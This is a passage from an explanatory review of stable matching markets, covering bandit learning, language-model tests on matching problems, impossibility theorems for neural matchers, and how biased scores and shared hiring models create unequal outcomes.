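Another approach runs deferred acceptance in every round on optimistic estimates, which add a bonus for employers that an applicant has rarely tried. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, recount that the first analysis of this method proved that it guarantees low player-pessimal regret but not low player-optimal regret. The second guarantee fails because an applicant may never learn the value of an employer that others keep taking.

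Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, point out that a platform could use this result to excuse giving some people poor outcomes. They require each round's matching to be stable according to the current estimates. Under this requirement, a platform without payments or other costs can't guarantee low player-optimal regret for everyone, an even distribution of regret, or high total welfare. If the platform can charge fees and arrange payments between partners, it can guarantee all three along with stability. Later algorithms achieved low player-optimal regret without payments, mostly in markets where only one side has to learn. They can do this by first having people try each partner in turn, without requiring stability during that time.

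The choice of who proposes also affects how much there is to learn. *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* (Hosseini, Roy and Zhang, 2024) recommends letting the side that knows its preferences propose to reach a stable matching. In its example, applicants a1 and a2 both prefer employer b1 to b2, while b1 prefers a1 and b2 prefers a2. The only stable matching is a1–b1, a2–b2. Suppose a1 wrongly believes that b2 is better. If the applicants propose, a1 is matched to b2 and a2 to b1, which is unstable under the true preferences. If the employers propose, a1 and a2 each get only one offer, so a1's mistake has no effect.

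In exchange for this reliability, the learning side gives up the proposer's advantage and may get worse matches. In Example 1, if the employers propose, each applicant gets a single offer and the result is stable whatever the applicants believe. The applicants don't need to learn anything, but they all get their last choice.

In *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Hosseini and Zhang (2024) study markets where both sides have to learn their preferences. They look for the stable matching with the highest total utility or the one that is best for the worst-off person. Their algorithms alternate between trying partners in rotation and using the matching that currently looks best. With ten people a side, the tenth cycle has 40 rounds of trials followed by 1,024 rounds with the chosen matching, so trials take up a shrinking share of the rounds.

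Maximising total utility requires more precise estimates than deferred acceptance does. In the smallest conflict, the choice between the two stable matchings depends on how strongly people prefer their first choices, so a small error can reverse the decision even if every estimated ranking is correct.

Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis instead measure progress by the smallest subsidy that would make a matching stable. If a1 and b1 are the only blocking pair, and would gain 0.3 and 0.1 by switching to each other, paying b1 0.1 to stay is enough. In their model, matched partners can also play a zero-sum game against each other, so people have to learn how to act with a partner as well as whom to prefer.

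Near-ties are still a practical obstacle. *Islands of Stability* (November 2026) tests matching language models with tasks. In a market with ten models and ten tasks, some options were so close that comparisons between them were effectively random, and sampling could not confirm the matching in the time allowed. The scores in these markets were reciprocal, so there was only one stable matching and no need to choose which side to favor.

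### Can language models do it?

A general-purpose language model can also try to match people from a written list of their rankings. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, tested seven models on markets with 10, 20 and 50 people a side. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned a stable matching in 68 percent of all cases. With 50 people a side and random rankings, it succeeded in 8 percent of cases, and the other six models never did.

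Giving the models the exact steps of deferred acceptance made no real difference, so missing instructions were not the problem. The stronger models also answered 96 to nearly 100 percent of simple questions about the rankings correctly, but small errors add up over a long procedure. With 50 people on each side and random rankings, deferred acceptance takes roughly 200 proposals. If a model handled each proposal correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would complete the procedure without a mistake only about 13 percent of the time.

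Correcting an existing matching was no easier. When given a matching with 50 people a side and a single blocking pair, even the advanced models often returned a matching with more blocking pairs. Further training on worked examples raised the success rate of one open model, QwQ-32B, from 83 to 100 percent with 10 people a side and from 24 to 100 percent with 20. With 50 a side, the model failed every time, before and after the training.

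*Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) found a similar decline on college admissions problems. As the markets grew, reasoning models followed the basic constraints better than other models, but they also struggled to avoid blocking pairs. *EconEvals* (2025) tested a harder task, in which a model doesn't see the rankings and has to learn from the blocking pairs in its earlier attempts. One strategy was to reconstruct parts of the rankings from those pairs and then run deferred acceptance.

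*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on matching problems, including some with tied rankings and stricter forms of stability. One of these forms rules out any two people who like each other at least as much as their partners, and a matching that satisfies it may not exist. When the models could answer that there was no solution, they did so too often, including in markets that had one. Pointing out blocking pairs barely helped in these cases, because there was no matching to correct.

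Letting the models write and run code improved their results, but they often used inefficient methods, even though fast algorithms for the matching problems are well known. With 10 people a side, their programs checked every possible matching. With 50, most programs for the matching problems ran past the 20-minute limit, and some of the others wrongly reported that no solution existed.

Newer models have overtaken those in these tests, so the success rates are out of date. When rankings have no ties, a language model also doesn't need to work through deferred acceptance in text, because the procedure takes only a few lines of code. Someone must still decide which side proposes. The 2025 test asked for the matching that is best for the proposers and scored models partly on how closely they reproduced it, so a compromise between the sides would have scored lower.

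## What do the impossibility theorems forbid a learned matcher to do?

A program that uses a trained network's fixed weights to return exactly one matching for every preference profile is a matching rule, just as deferred acceptance is, so the theorems apply to it. The proofs don't depend on how a rule reaches its answer, so a larger network or better training data doesn't exempt it from them. Endriss used only the fact that a rule has to return one of six matchings for Example 2, each of which is either unstable or incompatible with gender indifference.

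The conflict between stability and helping the worst-off person also applies to learned matchers, and it is much more common. With three people on each side, any learned matcher must miss one of these two goals on at least 1 in 72 preference profiles.

### What a symmetric network returns for Example 2

Some networks, such as WeaveNet without side labels, have full symmetry built in. Their output for Example 2 follows from this symmetry alone, so the result below is derived rather than taken from an experiment.

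Let rᵢⱼ be the probability that the network matches aᵢ with bⱼ. Renaming a1 as a2, a2 as a3 and a3 as a1, and doing the same on side B, leaves Example 2 unchanged. The table must stay unchanged too, so r₁₁ = r₂₂ = r₃₃, r₁₂ = r₂₃ = r₃₁ and r₁₃ = r₂₁ = r₃₂. Exchanging the sides also leaves the profile unchanged, so r₁₂ = r₂₁, which makes all six off-diagonal entries equal.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
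| a1 | x | y | y |
| a2 | y | x | y |
| a3 | y | y | x |

Each row adds up to 1, so x + 2y = 1. The diagonal entries, x, are for pairs who rank each other last. If x is larger than y, picking the largest entry in each row gives all six people their last choice, which is the matching that Bubboloni and colleagues showed a fully symmetric rule must return. If x isn't larger, each row has a tie for the largest entry.

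Training pushes the network towards the tie. With the previous section's scores, the instability penalty for this table is x(1 + 3x)/3. The penalty is 4/3 when everyone gets their last choice and falls to zero only when x is zero, which makes every other entry one half.

WeaveNet's other two penalties are also zero at that point, because the rows and columns agree and the two sides do equally well on average. Either stable matching would have a higher total penalty, since one side would do better. More training therefore can't be expected to break the tie. Sone and colleagues write that picking the largest entries is safe when the table is symmetric and its rows and columns each add up to 1. This table meets both conditions, but its largest entries still don't determine a matching.

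The result then depends on how the program handles ties:

- If it takes the first of the equal entries in each row, a1 gets b2, but a2 and a3 both get b1, so the output isn't a matching.
- If it goes down the rows and skips employers that already have a partner, a1 gets b2, a2 gets b1, and a3 is left with b3. Those two rank each other last, and the matching is unstable.
- If it uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the matching with the highest total, the two stable matchings tie at 3/2. The order in which the algorithm processes the rows and columns decides between them.

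Suppose the program settles the last tie by giving a1 the employer with the lower number. Then a1 gets b2, and everyone in A gets their first choice. If we swap the numbers of b2 and b3, the same program gives a1 their second choice and everyone in B their first, so which side gets its first choices depends on how these two employers are numbered.

Networks that model physical systems face the same obstacle. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) points out that a network with built-in symmetry can't produce an output less symmetric than its input. Each stable matching in Example 2 is less symmetric than the profile, since exchanging the sides turns one into the other.

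Built-in symmetry helps in Example 1. A symmetric network must give one value to the three pairs who rank each other second and another value, y, to the other six pairs, so it can't return either of the lopsided stable matchings. The instability penalty is y²/3, which is zero only when everyone gets their second choice for certain.

Markets with an even number of people on each side are harder because no fully symmetric rule exists for them. In the smallest conflict, with two people on each side, a symmetric network must put one half in all four cells of its output table. Sone and colleagues compared WeaveNet with conventional algorithms at 20, 30 and 100 people on each side. These sizes are all even, so each has preference profiles for which converting the table into a matching must either break the symmetry or fail.

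### Losing the symmetry without a tie

That last step can also violate gender indifference when no entries are equal. Suppose a symmetric network returns this table for some profile:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| a2 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| a3 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Picking the largest entry in each row gives the matching a1–b1, a2–b2, a3–b3. If the two sides are swapped, the network returns the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so the program now picks the largest entry in each original column. It picks a1 for both b1 and b2, so it fails on a profile it could handle before the swap. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this because the matching with the highest total of entries is the same whichever side is in the rows. It still needs a tie-break for Example 2.

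### Four exits and their prices

In a section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), Lawrence, Xie and Smidt describe two ways to handle a symmetric input that needs a less symmetric output. A designer can supply information that the input lacks, or treat all the possible outputs as equally valid. In matching, the first means telling the network which side is which, and the second means returning a lottery. A designer can also tolerate some unstable matchings, or promise good results only on the kind of market used in training.

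**A lottery** can choose fairly between the two stable matchings in Example 2, and the tied table already describes one. Only those two matchings avoid the diagonal, so a program that draws a matching with the table's probabilities picks each with probability 1/2. One side still loses the draw, and people have to trust that nobody repeated it until a convenient result came up. Ravindranath and colleagues also cite a proof that, even with lotteries, no rule can combine honesty with Pareto efficiency and a guarantee that nobody gets an unacceptable partner.

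The asymmetric version of WeaveNet avoids the impossibility by adding a label for each side to its input. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) calls this kind of change external, because only the input breaks the symmetry and the network's design remains symmetric. The fully connected network of Ravindranath and colleagues needs no label, since position in the input already distinguishes workers from firms.

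A label lets the network settle Example 2, but the network may then favour the same side in every market. This can be reasonable if the designer has a reason that isn't in the preferences, such as Gale and Shapley's view that colleges exist for students. Otherwise, the designer could toss a coin for each market to assign the labels, but that makes the procedure a lottery again. Xie and Smidt's own method is similar. They leave the network unchanged and feed it an extra object from a set designed around the symmetries of the input and output.

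**Some unstable matchings.** The drawback is blocking pairs, and how much they matter depends on whether people can leave their assigned partners. In Example 2, a designer who insists on treating the sides alike can still give four people their first or second choice, but the other two then get their last.

Ravindranath and colleagues prove that a network's expected instability is zero if and only if the network is ex ante stable on every profile except a set with probability zero. The guarantee therefore depends on the distribution of profiles, and an average over a finite sample guarantees less. A change in market size may weaken it. With uniformly random rankings and 30 people a side, WeaveNet returned a stable matching in 98.1 percent of markets when trained on markets of that size, but in 94.6 percent when trained on markets with 20 a side. For a version trained to minimise the balance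 cost, in markets where only one side agreed on a popular group, the share fell from 98.8 to 88.9 percent.

The published designs mostly combine these exits.

| Design | How it avoids the contradiction | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ravindranath and colleagues | Returns a lottery, and can tell the sides apart by position | Exact stability, and any built-in equal treatment of the sides |
| Sone and colleagues, symmetric version | Returns some unstable matchings, and sometimes no matching | A guarantee of stability |
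| Sone and colleagues, asymmetric version | Labels the sides, and also returns some unstable matchings | Built-in equal treatment, and a guarantee of stability |
| Maruo and colleagues | Lets people choose in turn | Stability, in exchange for honesty |
| Sun and Yokoo | Gives students probabilities and treats schools differently | Equal roles for the two sides, and exact stability |

None of these workarounds lets a network satisfy both stability and the original maximin axiom, because some profiles have only one stable matching, and neither a label nor a coin toss can add another.

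### What the theorems leave open

A learned matcher could be stable on all 46,656 profiles with three people a side and satisfy gender indifference on all but two of them. It could also always return the stable matching with the lowest sex-equality cost. The theorems set no minimum for the average inequality between the sides, and they don't explain the instability in the experiments. WeaveNet failed to find a stable matching in 1.9 percent of random markets with 30 people a side, and a better network could reduce that error rate.

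A learned matcher may still have difficulty near the profiles where the theorem applies. Suppose people submit ratings instead of rankings, and the ratings in Example 2 are perfectly symmetric except that a1 rates b2 0.01 higher than before. A rule that treats the sides alike can now choose a stable matching, say the one that gives A its first choices. In the mirror image, where b1 rates a2 0.01 higher instead, the rule must choose the other stable matching. The two inputs are almost identical, but all six people get different partners. A network whose output changes gradually with its input will have difficulty switching so abruptly, and a rating error of 0.01 could determine which matching is chosen.

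### Why average scores miss the failures

Sone and colleagues tested each setting on 1,000 random markets. With 30 people a side, the chance that a random profile is its own mirror image is 1 in a number with 973 digits, so no random test will include one. Random tests can also miss more common failures. If a network fails in 0.3 percent of markets, 1,000 tests have about a 5 percent chance of showing no failure.

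An average can also hide large gaps between the two sides in individual markets. WeaveNet's average sex-equality cost with 30 people a side was about 16, while the largest possible cost is 870. In principle, the average would be about the same if the sides fared equally in 98 percent of markets and, in the other 2 percent, everyone on one side got their first choice and everyone on the other got their last. Reporting the worst cases along with the mean would show whether this happens.

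The sex-equality cost is also limited as a test because it is an absolute difference and doesn't show which side did better. Sone and colleagues concluded from average costs and the share of stable matchings that the asymmetric version of WeaveNet is safe to use in any situation. Those figures would be the same whether the advantage alternated between the sides or always went to side A.

Several simple tests would reveal more:

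- Keep the sign of the difference. If both sides' rankings come from the same distribution, a rule that treats the sides alike has an average signed difference of zero.
- Run each test market twice, once with the sides exchanged, then swap the second result back and compare. The comparison has to use the final matching, since the table may be symmetric when the matching isn't.
- Renumber the people at random and check that only the names in the output change.
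- Build profiles that are their own mirror image, by choosing side A's rankings freely and copying them to side B with the letters exchanged.

The last test can use Bubboloni and colleagues' extension of Example 2 to larger markets, which provides a hard case with exactly two stable matchings at any size. If A wins no matter how the tester renumbers the people, the network or the program is using the letters. If the winner changes with the numbering, an arbitrary tie-break is probably deciding the result.

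Example 2 is also a quick way to check the software. If a network that should be symmetric returns a table with clearly different off-diagonal values, something in the code is treating people differently.

### Learning from deferred acceptance

Some learned matchers train on solved examples instead of penalties. If the solutions come from deferred acceptance with A proposing, they favor A. A network that imitates them perfectly violates gender indifference, as deferred acceptance does, and reproduces the full gap between the sides. The training error won't reveal this, because it measures only how far the network's answers are from the example solutions.

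A symmetric network can't copy the advantage. Its output for a market determines its output for the market's mirror image, so the two training examples set different targets for the same output. One target is the matching that is best for A, and the other, after the names are swapped back, is the matching that is best for B. If both examples are equally common, the usual measures of error are lowest when the network gives each matching a probability of one half.

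In Example 1, a symmetric network would therefore learn to toss a coin between the two extremes and give the compromise zero probability. The same network trained with the instability penalty would choose the compromise. The difference comes entirely from the training target, and the labels could instead come from an algorithm that looks for compromises.

Examples of past decisions can pass on an advantage in the same way. If employers did better in the examples used to train Maruo and colleagues' network, and the public information about people reveals who is an employer, the network can learn to let employers choose first.

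### Does the 1989 theorem make fairness more pressing for deep learning?

Ren and colleagues mention Masarani and Gokturk's impossibility result and then say that fairness is important in designing matching algorithms, "especially algorithms based on deep learning". A reader could easily take the theorem to be the reason, but they don't claim that it is.

The theorems also apply to deep learning. No learned matcher can always produce a single matching that is stable and treats both sides alike, so its developer has to decide which condition to relax.

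The theorem applies equally to deferred acceptance, a neural network and a clerk following written rules, so it doesn't justify the survey's word "especially". It also doesn't support the survey's next point, that unfairness usually comes from heterogeneous data, because cleaner data would not remove the conflict in Example 2.

There is a better reason for the emphasis in the survey's discussion of interpretability, where Ren and colleagues describe most matching systems based on deep learning as black boxes. With deferred acceptance, anyone can find out which side proposes and prove what that side gains. A developer who trains a neural network may favor one side without knowing it, through the labels, the training examples or the way a library function breaks ties.

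## How does bias in mixed training data become an unfair matching?

The theorems take everyone's rankings as given, but most deployed matchers have to produce the rankings first. Ren and colleagues call a matching problem explicit when people submit their own preference lists, as doctors do to a clearinghouse, and implicit when a program has to infer the lists from data. An implicit matcher scores each possible pair and sorts the scores to produce the rankings. A dating site may predict whom a user will like from past clicks, and an employer's software may predict how well an applicant will do from a résumé or a test. Any error in these predictions is already in the rankings when the matching begins.

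### Data from unlike groups

Ren and colleagues attribute the bias of unfair algorithms mostly to heterogeneous data. They cite *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), which describes such data as "generated by subgroups with their own characteristics and behaviors".

Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary study of pasta and body mass index among athletes, people with normal activity levels and people who don't exercise. Within each group, those who eat more pasta have a lower index. But the groups that eat more pasta have a higher index, so a single line fitted to everyone slopes upwards, and advice based on that line would be the opposite of advice based on the trends within groups. If the next survey includes more people from one group, the upward trend almost disappears, although nothing has changed within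 any group.

Mixed data doesn't have to produce a biased model. Mehrabi and colleagues say only that it can, and they list the design of the algorithm as a separate source of unfairness. There are several ways it can go wrong:

- **Too few examples of a group.** If a company has records of 10,000 employees from group X and 100 from group Y, and both groups vary equally, an average estimated for Y has a random error ten times as large.
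- **One model fitted to unlike groups.** Doctors diagnose diabetes from a blood marker, HbA1c, whose levels differ in complicated ways between the sexes and between ethnic groups. A single model is unlikely to suit everyone, even if the training data represents all groups equally.
- **Labels that record past prejudice.** If managers used to promote too few people from Y, a model that predicts promotions accurately also predicts the managers' prejudice.
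- **Measures that mean different things in different groups.** COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, counts earlier arrests, including those of friends and family. Police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, so the same behaviour leads to more arrests there.

Biased measurements and unequal group sizes often occur together. Suppose a company tests applicants in a language that is native to everyone in group X and foreign to everyone in group Y. On average, people in X who score t on the test perform at level t at work. People in Y who score t perform at t + 10, because the language holds them back more on the test than at work. The company fits one model to 900 employees from X and 100 from Y, using only the test score, and scores have the same distribution in both groups. The best fit predicts t + 1, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The model overrates X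 by 1 point and underrates Y by 9, but its average error over all employees is zero.

Adding more data on Y doesn't change the matching if the matcher uses only the order of the predictions. With 500 employees from each group, the best fit is t + 5, which overrates X by 5 points and underrates Y by 5. The errors are now the same size, but applicants are ranked as before because both models order them by test score. Under either model, someone from Y has to be 10 points better than someone from X to get the same prediction.

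Telling the model who belongs to Y would help here, because the test underrates everyone in Y by the same amount on average. But groups are often varied. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) gives the example of disability, a category whose members may have more differences than similarities. A correction that is right for the group on average can be wrong for many people in it, and a measurement of harm to the whole group can miss harm to some of its members.

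### How one wrong score changes other people's jobs

Three job applicants from group X have true scores of 90, 80 and 70 (X90, X80 and X70), and three from group Y have true scores of 88, 78 and 68 (Y88, Y78 and Y68). All six rank the employers in the order b1 to b6, and every employer wants the applicant with the highest score. The employers see only a model's predictions, and the model multiplies Y's scores by 0.85, which turns 88, 78 and 68 into 74.8, 66.3 and 57.8.

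| Employer | Hires by true scores | Hires by predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| b1 | X90 | X90 |
| b2 | Y88 | X80 |
| b3 | X80 | Y88 |
| b4 | Y78 | X70 |
| b5 | X70 | Y78 |
| b6 | Y68 | Y68 |

Y88 drops from the second job to the third, and Y78 from the fourth to the fifth. The new matching is stable under the predicted scores but has two blocking pairs under the true scores. Y88 would rather work for b2, and b2 would rather have Y88 than X80 if it knew the true scores. The same is true of Y78 and b4. Neither pair is likely to act on this, because the employers don't know they have a reason to. Stability is usually tested in practice by whether people leave their matches for each other, so the test won't reveal the problem.

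The biased matching meets all four of Masarani and Gokturk's conditions when we apply them to the predicted rankings. It is the only stable matching, so both versions of deferred acceptance return it. Every applicant ranks b6 last, so every matching has a worst rank of 6 and is maximin optimal. The only relabelling that preserves this profile swaps each applicant with the employer in the same position, and it also preserves the matching.

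The unfairness to Y88 and Y78 therefore comes entirely from the inputs. Even if the 1989 theorem were false and some rule satisfied the four axioms on every profile, that rule would still return this matching, because no other matching is stable under the predicted scores.

An error in one person's score can also change the result for people whose scores are correct. Suppose the model scores everyone correctly except X70, whom it rates at 95. Each employer has only one vacancy, so when X70 takes the job at b1, X90 moves down to b2 and displaces Y88, who moves to b3. X80 then moves to b4 and Y78 to b5, the job X70 would otherwise have had. Five of the six applicants now have the wrong job, but an audit that compares predicted scores with true scores would find only one error.

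Some errors are too small to make a difference. Y88 stays ahead of X80 if the multiplier is above 80/88 (about 0.91), and Y78 stays ahead of X70 if it is above 70/78 (about 0.90). In a larger market the scores are closer together, so a much smaller bias is enough to change someone's place.

The harm is greater when there aren't enough jobs. If only b1 to b4 are hiring, matching on the true scores gives two jobs to each group. Matching on the predicted scores gives three to X and one to Y, and leaves Y78 unemployed.

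### A small bias and a high cutoff

Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, calculate how much a bias of this kind matters in a large market with too few places. Their model has two institutions, which could be colleges or employers, and two groups of candidates with the same distribution of ability. In the main version, the groups are equally large and everyone prefers institution 1. Each candidate has two independent qualities, v₁ and v₂, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Institution 1 judges candidates by v₁, and institution 2 judges them by

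γv₁ + (1 − γ)v₂.

The correlation parameter γ determines how much the institutions agree. When γ is 1, they use the same score, and when γ is 0, institution 2 considers only the quality that institution 1 ignores. The bias parameter β multiplies every score of the disadvantaged group, like the 0.85 in the example above, so there is no bias when β is 1.

Each institution has enough places for a fraction c of one group. Suppose c is 0.2. Institution 1 could fill all its places with the best fifth of the advantaged group, who all score at least 0.8. The best candidate in the disadvantaged group scores β. If β is below 0.8, institution 1 fills up before it reaches that candidate. In general, it takes nobody from the disadvantaged group when β < 1 − c, although the two groups are equally able.

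When β is just above this threshold, the matching is still much more biased than the scores. The cutoff s at institution 1 must fill its places exactly, so (1 − s) + (1 − s/β) = c. With β at 0.85, s is about 0.827, and institution 1 admits 17.3 percent of the advantaged group and 2.7 percent of the disadvantaged group. A 15 percent cut in scores produces a ratio of more than six to one because the places go to people at the top of the scale, where the cut leaves few members of the disadvantaged group.

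Kumar and Vishnoi summarise the whole matching by the representation ratio. In this case it is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets a place at either institution, divided by the same share of the advantaged group. A ratio of 1 means that both groups do equally well. With c at 0.2 and β at 0.85, their formulas give these results:

| γ | Advantaged candidates with a place | Disadvantaged candidates with a place | Representation ratio |
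|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.9% | 7.1% | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 30.1% | 9.9% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 26.5% | 13.5% | 0.51 |

The disadvantaged group does better when the institutions agree. A second opinion gives people another chance, but both opinions have the same bias. When γ is 1, institution 1 has already taken the advantaged candidates with the highest scores. Institution 2 chooses from the next-highest scorers, among whom the disadvantaged group is well represented, and admits slightly more of that group than of the advantaged group. When γ is 0, institution 2 uses a new score, and many of the remaining advantaged candidates score at the top, so the bias has its full effect again.

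The difference is largest when places are scarce. If c is 0.02 and β is 0.98, the formulas give a ratio of about 0.34 when the institutions agree completely. When they judge independent qualities, the ratio is about 0.005, so a bias of 2 percent excludes the disadvantaged group almost entirely.

These results assume an unlimited number of candidates. Kumar and Vishnoi also simulated markets with 250 candidates in each group, c = 0.2 and β = 0.9. The average ratio was 0.44 when γ was 0 and 0.63 when γ was 1, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.13, so the ratio in a single real market could be far from the average. The advantage of agreement is proved only when β is at least 1 − c and c is below one half. When β is below 1 − c, more agreement can make the ratio worse.

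### Groups whose rankings agree to different degrees

Employers or colleges may agree more about the members of one group than about those of another. In *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022, revised December 2025) show that this difference alone can make a matching unequal, even if each individual ranking treats the groups alike.

Suppose two colleges each admit anyone they score in the top quarter. Members of group H get the same score from both colleges, while members of group L get two independent scores. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so an inspector who looked at only one college would find that it accepts a quarter of each group. But someone in H who misses the cutoff at one college also misses it at the other, so only 25 percent of H get a place. In L, the chance of missing both cutoffs is 0.75 × 0.75, so about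 44 percent get a place. Members of both groups have a 25 percent chance of getting into their favourite college, so the whole difference comes from members of L who miss the cutoff there but meet it at the other college.

Castera and colleagues prove that a group's members are more likely to end up without a place as their own scores become more correlated across colleges, and less likely to as other groups' scores do. Higher correlation in any group also gets more students from every group into their first choice. When colleges' scores agree, they admit fewer different people at a given cutoff, so they have to lower their cutoffs to fill their places. The proofs assume that cutoffs fall as correlation rises, which they prove for two colleges, and for more if preferences and capacities are symmetric.

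This is compatible with Kumar and Vishnoi's finding that more agreement helps the disadvantaged group, because the two models make different assumptions. In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, γ raises agreement about both groups at once, and institutions undervalue one group. Castera and colleagues raise agreement about one group at a time, and their result doesn't require bias.

Ordinary admission rules can make schools' rankings more correlated for one group of students than for another. Chile's school system gives children priority at a school that a sibling attends. In 2023, 21.3 percent of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6 percent of other students. Because the priority usually applies at only one school, it makes a student's standing vary more between schools. The disadvantaged group therefore gains both from the priority and from having less correlated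 rankings. Optional admission tests can have a similar effect. A test score that every college sees makes the colleges' rankings of a student agree more, and some groups take the test more often than others. Learned scores can do the same if the training data is more informative about one group than another.

### Many employers, one model

Rankings agree most when employers buy them from the same supplier. This is usually called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire one after another in random order. Each firm takes the best remaining candidate according to either its own private ranking or an algorithm's ranking that it shares with others. The firms can end up with weaker staff by sharing the algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any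 of the private rankings.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the comparison to stable matchings in a large market. All firms want the most able applicants but see only noisy estimates of ability. Under monoculture, the firms share one estimate of each applicant; otherwise, each firm makes its own. An applicant gets a job if at least one estimate is above the firms' common cutoff. If there are many separate estimates and extreme errors are rare enough, an able applicant almost certainly has one above the cutoff, and the cutoff rises until it excludes nearly everyone else. With one shared estimate, an unlucky error can shut an able applicant out of every firm.

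Monoculture doesn't change how many people get jobs, because the number of vacancies stays the same, but it does change who gets them. Under monoculture, anyone who passes one firm's cutoff passes them all and can take their first choice. Peng and Garg therefore find that applicants do better on average, although some able ones do worse. They say their results don't address the spread of racial or socioeconomic bias.

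In the six-applicant example, the bias does more harm because every employer shares it. If b4 alone used accurate scores, it would choose Y78 over X70, and Y78 would be back in the right job. If b2 alone used accurate scores, it would hire Y88. When all six employers use the biased model, neither applicant can find one that scores them accurately.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act on shared advice. In its model, such monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But the total can stay high while one group bears most of the losses. In the table above, b2 and b4 each lose 8 points of ability, b3 and b5 each gain 8, and the employers' total is unchanged.

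### What researchers have measured in hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each position, a model classified applicants as recommended or not recommended. On average, 41.8 percent of applications were not recommended, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

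US guidelines treat a gap between racial groups as a possible sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 percent failed it for Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9 percent of the applications from Black applicants and 14.7 percent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the highest group's rate in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants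 and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

The combined figures at pymetrics hid gaps between groups, but combining data can also create a gap. In a well-known case that Mehrabi and colleagues describe, the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to discriminate against women in graduate admissions, even though within departments women did as well as men or slightly better. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

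Bommasani and colleagues also checked how often applicants were rejected for every position they sought. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If the models had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none. They compared these figures with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every company was about what independent decisions would produce.

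Some of the agreement at pymetrics arose because 42 models each served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. A more common reason was probably that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But someone who applied to a realistic range of positions would have needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

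The study doesn't show whether the models were wrong about the people they rejected, because it didn't test whether the games predict performance at work. It also understates the number of positions that fail the four-fifths test, since about 60 percent of applicants didn't give their race.

Language models may now bring the same problem to employers who use different suppliers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with ratings they made themselves. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and the more accurate models had more of their mistakes in common. The researchers then simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews if the firms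 ranked people independently, compared with around 20 percent when each firm used a language model picked at random. The simulation assumed that every firm had the same job description, which makes agreement more likely.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training at which such agreement arises. They tested ten open models of moderate size, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, trained further to be useful as an assistant. Each model chose between two applicants for a vacancy. The researchers varied one applicant's name to suggest a race and gender, and the graduation date to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. They used 760 pairs of applicants in 76 occupations and asked each model about every variation 20 times.

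Post-training lowered the rate at which models chose older applicants by 3.6 percentage points, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. It also made the models agree more. The share of cases in which at least nine of the ten models usually rejected the same applicant rose from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. After post-training, this share was 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

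Most of the new agreement did not come from prejudice. Job history, degree and skills accounted for 16.5 percent of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3 percent, so the models had probably become better at recognising the stronger applicant. Each applicant also faced only one rival, and a weaker applicant should lose to a stronger one every time, so rejection by nearly every model is less alarming here than it sounds. The gap between age groups is harder to excuse, because Bone and colleagues compared the same applicants with different graduation dates. The models mostly preferred Black and female applicants to White and male ones, so a shared bias doesn't always follow the pattern of past discrimination.

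### When past matches become training data

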